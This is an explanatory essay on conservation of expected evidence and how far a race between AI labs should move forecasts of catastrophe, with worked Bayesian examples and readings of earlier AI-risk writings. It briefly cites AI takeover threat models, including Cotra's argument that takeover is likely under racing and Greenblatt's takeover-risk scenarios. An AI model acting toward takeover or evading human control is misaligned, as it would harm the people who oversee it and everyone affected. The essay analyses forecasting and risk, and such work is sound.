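# Conservation of expected evidence and the expected race between AI labs

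## What probability theory says about a forecast that comes true

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. Before someone sees a piece of evidence, the probability they give to a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The theorem applies to medical tests and elections as well as scientific experiments. It has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some of the events that alarm people in that field are ones they had predicted.

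One of those events is a race between the leading AI companies, often called labs. Many people who worried about advanced AI expected these companies to give up some safety for speed as they competed to build or release stronger systems. A company that holds a system back for months of testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, so each company has a reason to test less than it otherwise would. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written in the spring of 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalled that people worried about AI had long warned of "race dynamics". Within a few months, he noted, Google had gone into a "Code Red" about AI, and the chief executive of Microsoft had announced that "the race starts today".

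Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the labs would race, and they did. Her estimate of catastrophe is her probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. How far the race should move that estimate depends on three numbers that she should have had in mind before it began. In general, she can't conclude that the estimate should jump because a race is frightening, or that it should stay the same because she expected one.

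### Three numbers and their average

A probability in this setting measures how strongly a person believes something. Philosophers call it a credence, the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Call the forecaster Ruth, write E for the event that the labs race and H for the hypothesis that AI causes a catastrophe. (Ruth and her figures are illustrative, as is every figure below that comes without a source.) Her three numbers are:

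- P(E) = 0.9, her probability that the labs race.
- P(H|E) = 35%, the estimate of catastrophe she would hold if they did. The upright bar reads "given".
- P(H|not-E) = 10%, the estimate she would hold if they did not.

The last two are conditional estimates. Ruth can have both before anything has happened, just as a doctor can know before a scan what she would think after a positive result or a clear one.

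With these numbers, the labs race in 900 of a thousand equally likely futures, and 315 of those 900 end in catastrophe. They hold back in the other 100, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 325 catastrophes in all, so Ruth's estimate today is 32.5%.

When the race arrives, Ruth strikes out the 100 futures without one. Of the remaining 900, 315 end in catastrophe, so her estimate rises by 2.5 points to 35%. Had the labs held back, she would have struck out the 900 instead, and her estimate would have fallen by 22.5 points to 10 in 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this procedure, called conditionalization, in the same two steps: setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The remaining possibilities keep their old proportions because evidence that fits two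 possibilities equally well gives no reason to favour either.

The theorem takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The upper line follows from the law of total probability, because every catastrophic future either contains a race or lacks one. The lower line follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which the share of all futures with both a race and a catastrophe equals the share with a race times the share of race futures that end in catastrophe. The right-hand side is now an average of the two estimates Ruth might hold afterwards, each multiplied by the chance that she ends up holding it, so her estimate today equals that average.

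The name comes from the 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on rationality and AI risk. When a reader complained that nobody else seemed to know of such a law, Yudkowsky replied that he had coined the phrase but was certainly not the first to point out the fact. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, credits a 1983 paper by Goldstein for the equality. The LessWrong wiki lists two older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

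Yudkowsky opens the essay with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Judges counted a wicked life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but they also counted a good life as proof, since witches take care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt too. Anyone who heard about a single trial would have met only one side of this reasoning and might have found it plausible. The two sides are inconsistent because the probability of guilt before seeing the evidence is an average of the probabilities after each possible observation, and an average of two numbers can't be lower than both. So if seeing a race between AI labs would raise a forecaster's estimate of risk, not seeing one must lower it. She repeats the judges' mistake if restraint would also raise her estimate, on the ground, say, that labs which cooperate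 must be hiding something.

"Not seeing one" is the right phrase because labs could race in secret. Abram Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that making an observation has to be balanced against failing to make it, which is a wider category than observing the opposite. If E stands for a race that Ruth can see, her 10% has to cover secret races as well as real restraint, so a careful forecaster would set it a little higher than she would for restraint alone.

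The theorem constrains Ruth on the assumption that she will react to the race as she now thinks she should. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, an objector argued that the equations are true only at a single moment and so have no bearing on what happens when news arrives. Yudkowsky replied that a person's P(H|E) today is, by definition, the belief that person ought to hold later on seeing E. That person may not actually come to hold it. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle, called reflection, which ties present conditional probabilities to the probabilities one will hold tomorrow, and Spohn (2023) says it is well known to hold only under restrictions. In Carlsmith's example, a traveller with a flying phobia knows that once aboard he will think a crash much more likely, but he has no reason to adopt that opinion at home.

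Trouble starts when the conditional estimates someone states are not the ones they would in fact endorse on the day. Carlsmith works through this with GPT-6, in 2023 still a hypothetical model. Say there is an 80% chance that it turns out "scary smart", with catastrophe at 50% if it does and 10% if it does not. The average is 42%. Now take a person who, because the model is still far off, writes down 20% in place of 50% and so arrives at 18% overall, but who would leap to 50% on meeting the real thing. Carlsmith offers this person a deal: sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. By the person's stated numbers the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so $30 looks generous. On the day, the same person values it at $50 and has to hand it over for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, as Carlsmith concedes;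 the bet only makes the inconsistency visible.)

### How far the estimate moves

Subtracting today's estimate from the later one gives a formula for the rise:

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(not-E) × [P(H|E) − P(H|not-E)]

The rise equals the probability Ruth had given to being wrong about the race, times the difference the race makes to the danger. For her, that is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 points. If the labs had held back, her estimate would have fallen by 0.9 × 25, or 22.5 points. The two moves cancel when each is multiplied by its own probability, since 0.9 × 2.5 and 0.1 × 22.5 both equal 2.25. As Yudkowsky describes the general pattern, a strong chance of weak evidence in one direction must go with a weak chance of strong evidence in the other.

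(The cancelling works for probabilities and for nothing else. Ruth's odds of catastrophe start at about 0.481 to 1, while the weighted average of her two possible later odds is about 0.496, so anyone who checks for balance in odds will find an imbalance that means nothing.)

Ruth's colleague Martin agrees with her about how dangerous things would be with and without a race, but he had given a race only a 50% chance. His estimate starts at 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 10% = 22.5%. When the labs race, it rises to 35%, an increase of 12.5 percentage points, five times as large as hers. Someone who had given a race only a 10% chance would have started at 12.5% and risen by 22.5 points.

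All three end at 35%, so the news brings Martin level with Ruth. Before the race, futures that contained one already accounted for 31.5 of her 32.5 points (0.9 × 35). A forecaster can call an event "priced in" when, as here, her earlier estimate counted both its probability and its consequences. That is why Ruth's number hardly moves, even though by her own figures a race makes catastrophe three and a half times as likely.

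A familiar point in the philosophy of science is that a successful prediction supports a theory more when the result is surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when observers on Arthur Eddington's expeditions found that the Sun bends starlight, as general relativity implied. Few physicists had expected the result, so it counted heavily for the theory. A result that everyone had confidently expected would have counted for much less, even if the theory had predicted it just as firmly.

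But a small update does not by itself show that someone expected the event. Suppose a forecaster gives a race a 50% chance and thinks that a race adds only 5 points to the danger. When the race happens, she moves by 2.5 points (0.5 × 5), just as Ruth did. Ruth moved little because she had expected the race, while this forecaster thinks racing scarcely matters. Their opinions about AI companies are very different, but we can see this only if we know how likely each thought a race was and how much danger she thought it would add.

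### A ceiling on the update

Forecasters often publish an estimate of catastrophe, and sometimes a probability for an event like a race, but seldom the conditional estimates that connect the two. Even then there is a limit on how far the event alone can push them. Futures with both a race and a catastrophe are a subset of futures with a catastrophe, so

P(H|E) × P(E) = P(H and E) ≤ P(H)

and dividing by P(E) gives

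P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E).

Ruth's ceiling is 32.5% divided by 0.9, or 36.1%. No belief about the dangers of racing could raise her estimate above that, provided that she stands by the 32.5% and the 90% and has learned only that there is a race. The table shows how the ceiling changes as the event becomes more expected, for starting estimates of 32.5% (Ruth's) and 5%.

| Probability given to the event beforehand | Ceiling from 32.5% | Largest possible rise | Ceiling from 5% |
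|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65.0% | 32.5 points | 10.0% |
| 0.60 | 54.2% | 21.7 points | 8.3% |
| 0.70 | 46.4% | 13.9 points | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 40.6% | 8.1 points | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 36.1% | 3.6 points | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 34.2% | 1.7 points | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 32.8% | 0.3 points | 5.1% |

A forecaster reaches the ceiling only when catastrophe is impossible without the event. General relativity met the same condition, since it could not be true unless starlight bent, so the eclipse result raised its probability as much as the prior probabilities allowed. Ruth stays a little under her ceiling, at 35%, because she thinks AI could also go badly if the labs hold back.

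The updated estimate also has a lower limit. Only 100 of Ruth's thousand futures lack a race, so at least 225 of her 325 catastrophes must happen in the 900 futures that have one, and 225 out of 900 is 25%. This limit would matter to someone who thinks racing makes the world safer, perhaps because it keeps a more careful company in front. When an event Ruth thought 90% likely happens, her estimate of 32.5% can therefore move only to somewhere between 25% and 36.1%, whatever she believes about the effects of racing.

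If Ruth nevertheless announces 50% after the race begins, something besides the race explains the change. She may have learned how hard the labs are racing, which is a separate question with its own probabilities, or her earlier numbers may never have been her real opinion.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced and agentic AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives at most about a 7.7% probability of catastrophe if such systems exist. To be consistent, he should have expected that on seeing a machine that exceeds people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average put the chance of catastrophe at no more than about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be "more than 8% scared", and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

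He considered whether the evidence that had come in meanwhile could justify the change, and allowed that it might. His other explanation was "whatever, I was just wrong", which seems more likely, since he says he realized fairly quickly after publishing that the number was too low. The ceiling is useful here as a check on the old 5%. Once the division had exposed a fault in that number, it would have been unreasonable to hold his new estimate down to 7.7% just to be consistent with it. Probability theory doesn't determine which of two inconsistent numbers to give up. Nor does it determine whether 90%, 35% and 10% were reasonable opinions for Ruth to begin with, a question on which Bayesians disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

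Carlsmith's rule of thumb extends the ceiling from one event to everything a person might learn. Under this rule, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their credence will grow x-fold. The chance that it doubles is at most a half, and the chance that it grows tenfold is at most a tenth. The proof again relies on the average of a person's possible future credences, weighted by their probability, being equal to today's credence. Suppose someone at 1% gave a 60% chance to being at 2% or higher next year. Those futures alone would contribute at least 1.2 percentage points to the average, which is already more than 1%, and the remaining futures cannot contribute less than zero. Mathematicians call this argument Markov's inequality. Jean Ville proved a stronger version in 1939, which shows that the chance of *ever* reaching x times today's credence is also at most 1 in x.

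The rule constrains people with very low estimates the most. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should allow at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. (Carlsmith adds that Thorstad has since called even this figure too generous and doubts that anyone can estimate such risks sensibly.) A sceptic can break the rule by reacting too strongly to a development that was easy to foresee. Someone who started at one in five million, and thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be, cannot double their estimate because of how impressive it was, let alone raise it to 1%. The rule applies equally to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping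 to 99% or below.

### Why the direction is often predictable

The theorem is about averages, but people who half-remember it often state it as a ban on predictable updates. On this reading, if Ruth knows that her estimate is about to go up, she should raise it now. The LessWrong wiki entry ends with a slogan that encourages this reading: "Once you know your destination, you are already there." Carlsmith finds the same idea in a post by the blogger Scott Alexander and in some of Yudkowsky's public remarks, though not in Yudkowsky's essay, where the claim is always about averages.

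In Carlsmith's counterexample, someone is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will tell them for certain. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise to 100%. But they should not raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the average of the two outcomes, 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0%, is the 99% they already have. Ruth's case is similar but less extreme, since she is 90% sure that her estimate will go up. If she moved to 35% before the labs had done anything, the average of her possible later estimates would still be 32.5%, so she would then expect her estimate to fall on average.

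Demski says the confusion is between the direction of a change in belief and its size. His example is a universal law that one mostly believes already. Each day without a counterexample should strengthen the belief slightly, and since a counterexample is unlikely on any given day, the believer can be confident that the belief will strengthen. The simplified rule is exactly true in symmetric cases, where the starting belief is 50-50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. Martin's case is close to this. He put the probability of a race at 50%, and his estimate was as likely to fall by 12.5 points as to rise by 12.5. The further P(E) is from a half, the more predictable the direction becomes, and the smaller the likely change is compared with the unlikely one.

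*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) argues that a run of updates in the same direction, such as from 0.60 to 0.63, 0.69 and then 0.72, is a poor sign that a forecaster is irrational, though it commonly raises that suspicion. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example that doesn't involve psychology. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and a market trades on whether a zero will come up. The right price at the start is about 65%. If no zero comes up, the price falls each day, to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 0%. No trader makes a mistake on any day, even though the price only falls, because each day there is a one-in-ten chance that it will jump to 100%. In another example from the same discussion, the price drifts upwards. A company trades at $100 a share and a buyer offers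 $200. The price jumps to about $170, then rises gradually towards $200 as the deal becomes less likely to collapse.

In both the die and takeover examples, the forecaster's probability drifts towards the outcome that actually occurs. Carlsmith thinks forecasters should usually expect this, so someone who believes a claim is probably false should expect to believe it less as evidence accumulates. On that view, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried over the years, and a steady increase in their worry would suggest that their original estimate was too low. Expected racing, however, belongs to an important class of exceptions.

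The example comes from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. You are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, it is 90% likely to be small and survivable and 10% likely to be big enough to kill you. Your probability of dying is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. You also think it 80% likely that you will find no sign a mile ahead, which would raise that probability to 10%. So you can predict that you will become more confident of something you think probably won't happen. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and the probability will drop to zero, which keeps the average at 8%.

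Ruth's situation is the same, with a race in place of the waterfall and a race that ends in catastrophe in place of the big waterfall. Most of the danger depends on a condition that will very likely hold, and she learns that the condition holds before she learns whether the danger is real. The one difference is that the river is safe without a waterfall, so the boater's 10% is the highest value possible, 8% divided by 0.8, while Ruth allows for some risk without a race, so her probability stays below its maximum. Grace has a second example that also shows the worry subsiding. At breakfast there is a 10% chance that the afternoon's long drive will be cancelled. As three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, the probability of a car accident today rises slightly, and then it falls with every mile driven safely.

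Carlsmith says that in all such cases, the good news and the bad news must be impossible to tell apart until late. If the boater could hear from a mile off whether the falls were big or small, her estimate would start moving towards the truth straight away, which for most boaters would mean downwards. He thinks it is an open question whether AI meets this condition, and that the answer depends on the details of each person's view. Someone who expects early warning signs in the AI systems themselves should be revising their estimate in response to those signs all along, and should not expect the race to be the main influence on it.

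In any case, the missing sign should raise the boater's estimate of her chance of dying by only two percentage points. If she passes the spot and now thinks the chance is 50%, the missing sign doesn't explain the increase. Either she has heard something about the height of the falls, or she never believed 8%.

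## Recovering what was expected before 2023

Almost nobody who worried about AI before 2023 recorded three numbers like Ruth's. To work out how far the labs' conduct should have moved a real forecaster, we first have to reconstruct P(E) from what that person wrote at the time. Dated text is more reliable than memory because of hindsight bias, people's tendency to recall having expected whatever happened. Here the bias would raise the remembered P(E), making the update look smaller than it should have been.

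"They expected a race" can refer to several forecasts: whether the labs would race at all (direction), how hard they would race and how much safety they would sacrifice (degree), how soon they would race (speed), and in what particular ways (detail). Six texts from 2013 to 2022 show how far well-known writers on AI risk had committed themselves on each.

### A race as the premise of a model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse a contest in which n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so every precaution makes a team's AI safer but the team less likely to win. The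 larger μ is, the more capability counts and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of s × e. Against this, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs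 an extra risk ε of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

This holds as long as μ is smaller than en. Above that point, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero.

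The result that the paper calls surprising is about information. Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 2. The formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. (When both μ and enmity are low, open information can be safer than private information, but ignorance is still the safest of all.)

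The paper says very little about what its authors expected. It assumes a race without assigning it a probability. It also leaves μ, e and n unset, and depending on their values, the equilibrium ranges from total safety to no precautions. When μ is at least en and nobody knows any team's capabilities, the teams compete to be first but still take every precaution, so they aren't racing in the sense of giving up safety for speed. A reader in 2013 could therefore have accepted all of the mathematics and held any P(E).

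Bostrom took up the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group, summarises the passage as a conditional claim that if several projects are close to AI and the first stands to gain a great deal, there "might be a 'race dynamic'" in which all sides sacrifice safety. The post also questions how much safety they would sacrifice. Bostrom allows that teams might cut precautions to the minimum, but a team that spends nothing on safety stands to win a worthless world. In many models, teams would therefore take less care than one would like but still take some.

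The same post includes a reply from Miles Brundage, who later worked at OpenAI. He had no doubt that companies would compete, since arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and AI, he wrote, "is already in one". He was less sure that safety would suffer. Customers might reward ethical companies and many researchers seemed to care about the problem, so the better firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. Brundage's P(E) in 2015 was therefore close to 100% if E means that companies compete, and possibly much lower if E means that they give up safety in order to compete. The claim now that "we always knew there would be a race" could refer to either.

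### Telling an assumption from a forecast

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, come closer to expecting restraint than the other authors do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they argue that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. They treat this as a collective action problem, in which all companies would do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to, and they think companies can solve it. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share large gains from cooperating, lose little if others don't reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

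This falls short of a prediction that the labs would cooperate. Askell and colleagues describe the paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" and say that they are not offering predictions. They concede that being first may not bring a great advantage in AI, which would give companies less reason to race. They also assume that companies are driven only by profit, though they say they don't find this plausible. So the race is their pessimistic scenario, and a reader they persuaded might well have given it a probability below Ruth's 90%.

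The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra was especially clear about her assumptions. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, she argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if a training method based on human feedback keeps working as models grow, companies take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover, and they train the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models become able to defeat all of humanity. She called the last assumption "racing forward". She adopted the assumptions about racing and weak safety efforts "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussion.

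Cotra's main conclusion is that the chance of takeover is above 50% given a race and two further conditions. This is a conditional estimate, so it implies nothing about P(E) in Ruth's notation. Her definition of racing is also demanding. A company that rushes out a chatbot in 2023 hasn't yet met it, because it could still pause before its models become that dangerous.

Further down, though, Cotra does make a forecast. She reports that many AI safety researchers were hoping or planning for the labs to slow down when they reached a danger zone, and says she is much less optimistic. She expects that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", will race to build it and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. If she was right about the other researchers, many people in the field had plans in mid-2022 that depended on restraint, and it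 would be wrong to attribute a P(E) near 100% to the whole field.

One way to separate an assumption from a forecast is to ask whether the text would have been wrong if the labs had held back. The equations in *Racing to the Precipice* would still be correct, and so might Cotra's argument about what follows from racing forward, but her expectation that everyone would feel pressure would have looked doubtful. An assumption is still weak evidence of what its author believed, since people seldom build a model around an event they think very unlikely. That may justify raising the bottom of the range for P(E), but not assigning the author a probability of 90%.

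Yudkowsky (2022) committed himself further in *AGI ruin*. The fourth of his 43 points, in the copy on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, is that humanity can't simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can. He argued that powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He thought that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only gain some time.

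Yudkowsky states this as fact, but the claim is false if developers can refrain for good. He forecasts that somebody will go ahead, which doesn't require every leading lab to cut corners. In his recurring example, a careful lab declines to run a dangerous system, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world six months or two years later. He gives no date for the event that starts those intervals.

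The passage also bears on Ruth's number for P(H|not-E). Yudkowsky thinks restraint by the big labs postpones the disaster but does little to prevent it, so his P(H|not-E) must be nearly as high as his P(H|E). News of a race would then change his P(H) very little, even if it surprised him.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is the most detailed of the six forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He made the forecast as realistic as he could, and a forum copy from August 2021 is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. In his 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In his 2024, China and the United States fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In his 2025, AI matches expert players at the board game Diplomacy,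 and in his 2026, useful AI assistants arrive.

The essay later became famous for its accuracy. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Kokotajlo's next scenario, includes the sentence "He got it all right" and then lists the exceptions. Chip controls and strong Diplomacy play came in late 2022, sooner than he had expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't appear. The essay's reputation may lead readers to assume that he had also predicted the race between labs.

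Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* never describes a company giving up safety for speed. Four companies own similar giant models in 2022, which implies competition, but in 2024 they refine their existing models instead of training much bigger ones, and they quickly fix the obvious misbehaviour that people notice. Kokotajlo may well have expected racing anyway, and in 2023 he used the phrase "priced in", but the evidence for that expectation would have to come from something else he wrote. In a note added after the release of ChatGPT, he recalled that in 2021 his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and that an unfinished chapter on 2027 ended in an AI takeover. A recollection tied to a draft is better evidence than memory alone, but this one is about timing and doesn't mention safety cuts.

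Each detail added to a scenario like this makes the whole less likely, so the probability of the whole story can't be used as Kokotajlo's probability for one event in it. If each of five yearly chapters had a 60% chance given the one before (an illustrative figure), the complete story would have a chance of about 8%. Kokotajlo himself expected the world to diverge from the story quickly.

### What the authors left open

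The table sets out what each author committed to about AI developers racing.

| Text | Direction | Degree | Speed | Detail | Probability of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Assumed | Anything from total safety to none, depending on μ, e, n and information | None | None | None |
| Bostrom, 2014, as summarised in *Superintelligence 28* | Possible, if projects are close and the prize is large | Safety sacrificed "on all sides", amount unclear | None | None | None |
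| Askell and colleagues, 2019 | A risk that companies can avert by cooperating | Less safety than society would want | None | Five factors that help cooperation | None |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Competition implied, safety cuts absent | None | Yearly dates for AI progress, none for racing | Rich on models, chips and propaganda | None |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Forecast that someone will go ahead | One reckless developer is enough | Gaps of six months to two years, with no starting date | Facebook AI Research as the example | None |
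| Cotra, 2022 | Assumed for the argument, with a separate forecast of pressure to race | "At least some pressure" | None | Perhaps an authoritarian government in front | None |

Most of the six texts give the same direction, if only as a premise or a possibility. The other columns are nearly empty. Somebody who had read all six by December 2022 would have had good reason to think a race likely, but could not have learned from them whether it would begin in 2023 or 2033, or whether the labs would shorten their safety tests by a tenth or drop them. None of the texts gives a probability for racing, so any P(E) that we assign to these authors is our own reading of their words.

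### From words to a range

It is better to interpret a sentence in stages. The reader first writes down the event the sentence describes, which is often not the event of interest. The reader then considers which probabilities would have led a sincere writer to choose those words, and uses the neighbouring sentences to rule out the highest and lowest values. "Might" on its own could mean anything from 10% to 90%, while "I expect" covers a much narrower range. Finally, the reader adjusts for the difference between the event described and the event of interest.

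Cotra's forecast is a good exercise in recovering a probability from wording. The figures here are illustrative, not hers. She writes that she expects event A: given that enormously powerful AI is possible, someone races to build it and everyone feels some pressure to keep up. A writer who thought A was 55% likely would probably have written something weaker, and one who thought it was 99% likely would hardly then say, as Cotra does, that people across the world might coordinate to be more careful. A plausible reading of her wording is therefore 70% to 90%.

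The event that matters here is E, that the leading labs give up some safety for speed. It differs from A because the "someone" in front could be a government, and because a lab can feel pressure without giving in to it. Suppose that if A happens, the labs race with a probability between 80% and 95%. They might also race without A, simply to win customers, so allow 30% to 50% for that. The law of total probability then gives

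lowest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

highest: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

The phrase "I expect" is translated here into a P(E) of 65% to about 90%. Cotra gave no deadline, so this range covers a race starting at any time. The probability of a race by the end of 2026 would be lower, because the race could come later.

For a forecaster with Ruth's conditional estimates, 35% with a race and 10% without, the rise is (1 − P(E)) × 25 points. At the lower end of the range for P(E), her estimate rises 8.8 points, from 26.3% to 35%. At the upper end, it rises 2.4 points, from 32.6% to 35%. The rise is therefore between about 2 and 9 points. This range is wide, but it rules out both the claim that a race should not have changed such a forecaster's estimate and the claim that it should have added 20 points.

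### When there is no record

Many people who worried about AI before 2023 never wrote anything about racing, or wrote it somewhere that nobody can now find. For them, it is most honest to use a wide range of earlier probabilities and give the update at both ends. The arguments in circulation at the time help to set the limits. Someone persuaded that the labs could cooperate might have put a race at 40%, and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky might have put it at 95% (both figures are again illustrative). With Ruth's conditional estimates, the rise is 15 points for the first person and 1.25 for the second. Reporting only the midpoint, about 8, would wrongly suggest that somebody knows what the person used to think. The person's own memory of having been 95% sure shouldn't narrow the range either, since hindsight bias would produce that memory whatever they had actually expected.

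How much this vagueness matters depends on what else the forecaster can recover. If she still stands by her conditional estimates, she ends at 35% whatever her old P(E) was, as Ruth and Martin both did, and only the size of the change is uncertain. More often, she can recover only a single overall estimate from before the race. Suppose it was 32.5%, and she has always thought a race would make catastrophe three and a half times as likely. If her old P(E) was 95%, consistency puts her at about 34% today, and if it was 40%, at about 57%. Her uncertainty about her old P(E) therefore makes her uncertain about what she should believe now. The ceiling of P(H)/P(E) helps little, because it is 81% if P(E) was 40%. It would be worth searching for an old email, a bet, or a funding proposal that made sense only if the labs were going to cooperate.

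## Separating the fact of racing from its degree, speed and details

Ruth gave a race between the labs a 90% chance, so news of one raises her estimate of catastrophe by only 2.5 points, from 32.5% to 35%. That calculation treats a race in which each company trims a week from its testing schedule the same as one in which companies release systems that their own staff think are dangerous. Most of the writers who discussed a race before 2023 also left its degree and speed open. Someone who correctly expected a race may still do most of her updating when she learns how severe and how fast it is.

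### Four levels of racing

Suppose Ruth replaces "race or no race" with four race levels. At the lowest level, the labs give up no safety for speed. In a mild race, they shorten some tests but keep their main safeguards. In a strong race, they regularly drop precautions that their own staff want to keep. In an extreme race, a lab drops almost any precaution that would make it lose its place. Her probabilities for the levels and her estimates of the chance of catastrophe at each are again illustrative.

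| Race level | Probability beforehand | Estimate of catastrophe at that level | Futures in a thousand | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Mild | 0.40 | 15% | 400 | 60 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 45% | 300 | 135 |
| Extreme | 0.20 | 60% | 200 | 120 |

The last column adds up to 325, so Ruth starts at 32.5%, as before. When she learns only that there is a race, she strikes out the first row. That leaves 315 catastrophes in 900 futures, or 35%, also as before.

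Her 35% is an average over three kinds of race, and if she learned which kind she was in, she would move to 15%, 45% or 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, those moves average 17.8 points. The expected move from learning whether the labs would race at all was only 4.5 points (a 90% chance of moving 2.5 and a 10% chance of moving 22.5). By her own figures, then, the degree of racing matters about four times as much as the fact of it. The 36.1% ceiling on her updated estimate doesn't rule out these larger moves, because it applies only while the existence of a race is all she has learned.

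The most probable level is a mild race, and learning that the race is mild would lower her probability of catastrophe to 15%, less than half of what it was when she thought there might be no race. So learning only that there is a race would raise her probability slightly, but learning that the race is mild would lower it a lot.

The philosopher Paul Draper says that arguments that stop at the general fact commit the "fallacy of understated evidence". A blog post, *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011), collects his examples from arguments about God. Theists argue that intelligent life is more likely if God exists than if nature is all there is. Draper is willing to grant such a claim for the sake of argument, but he adds that, given that intelligent life exists, a universe not teeming with it is more likely if nature is all there is. Someone who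 reports only the first fact misleads the audience without saying anything false. "The labs are racing, as predicted" can mislead in the same way, whether the omitted detail is that the race is mild or that it is extreme.

The degree of racing matters more the further apart a forecaster's conditional estimates lie. It would not matter to someone who put catastrophe at 35% in a mild, a strong and an extreme race alike, but few people who have written down graded estimates give the same figure for every degree. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five scenarios, A to E, with progressively less political will to deal with the danger and less lead time for safety work. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes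 a dedicated effort. His scenarios grade political will and lead time, which overlap with racing but are not the same thing, and his estimates are spread even more widely than Ruth's.

### Inferring the level from what the labs do

No lab announces which level of race it is in, so Ruth has to infer the level from conduct. Suppose she sees a lab lower a safeguard and give as its reason that a rival has already done so. She thinks the chance of seeing this within the first year is 0.10 in a mild race, 0.30 in a strong one and 0.60 in an extreme one. (With no race, the chance is zero by definition.)

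She multiplies the futures at each level by these chances:

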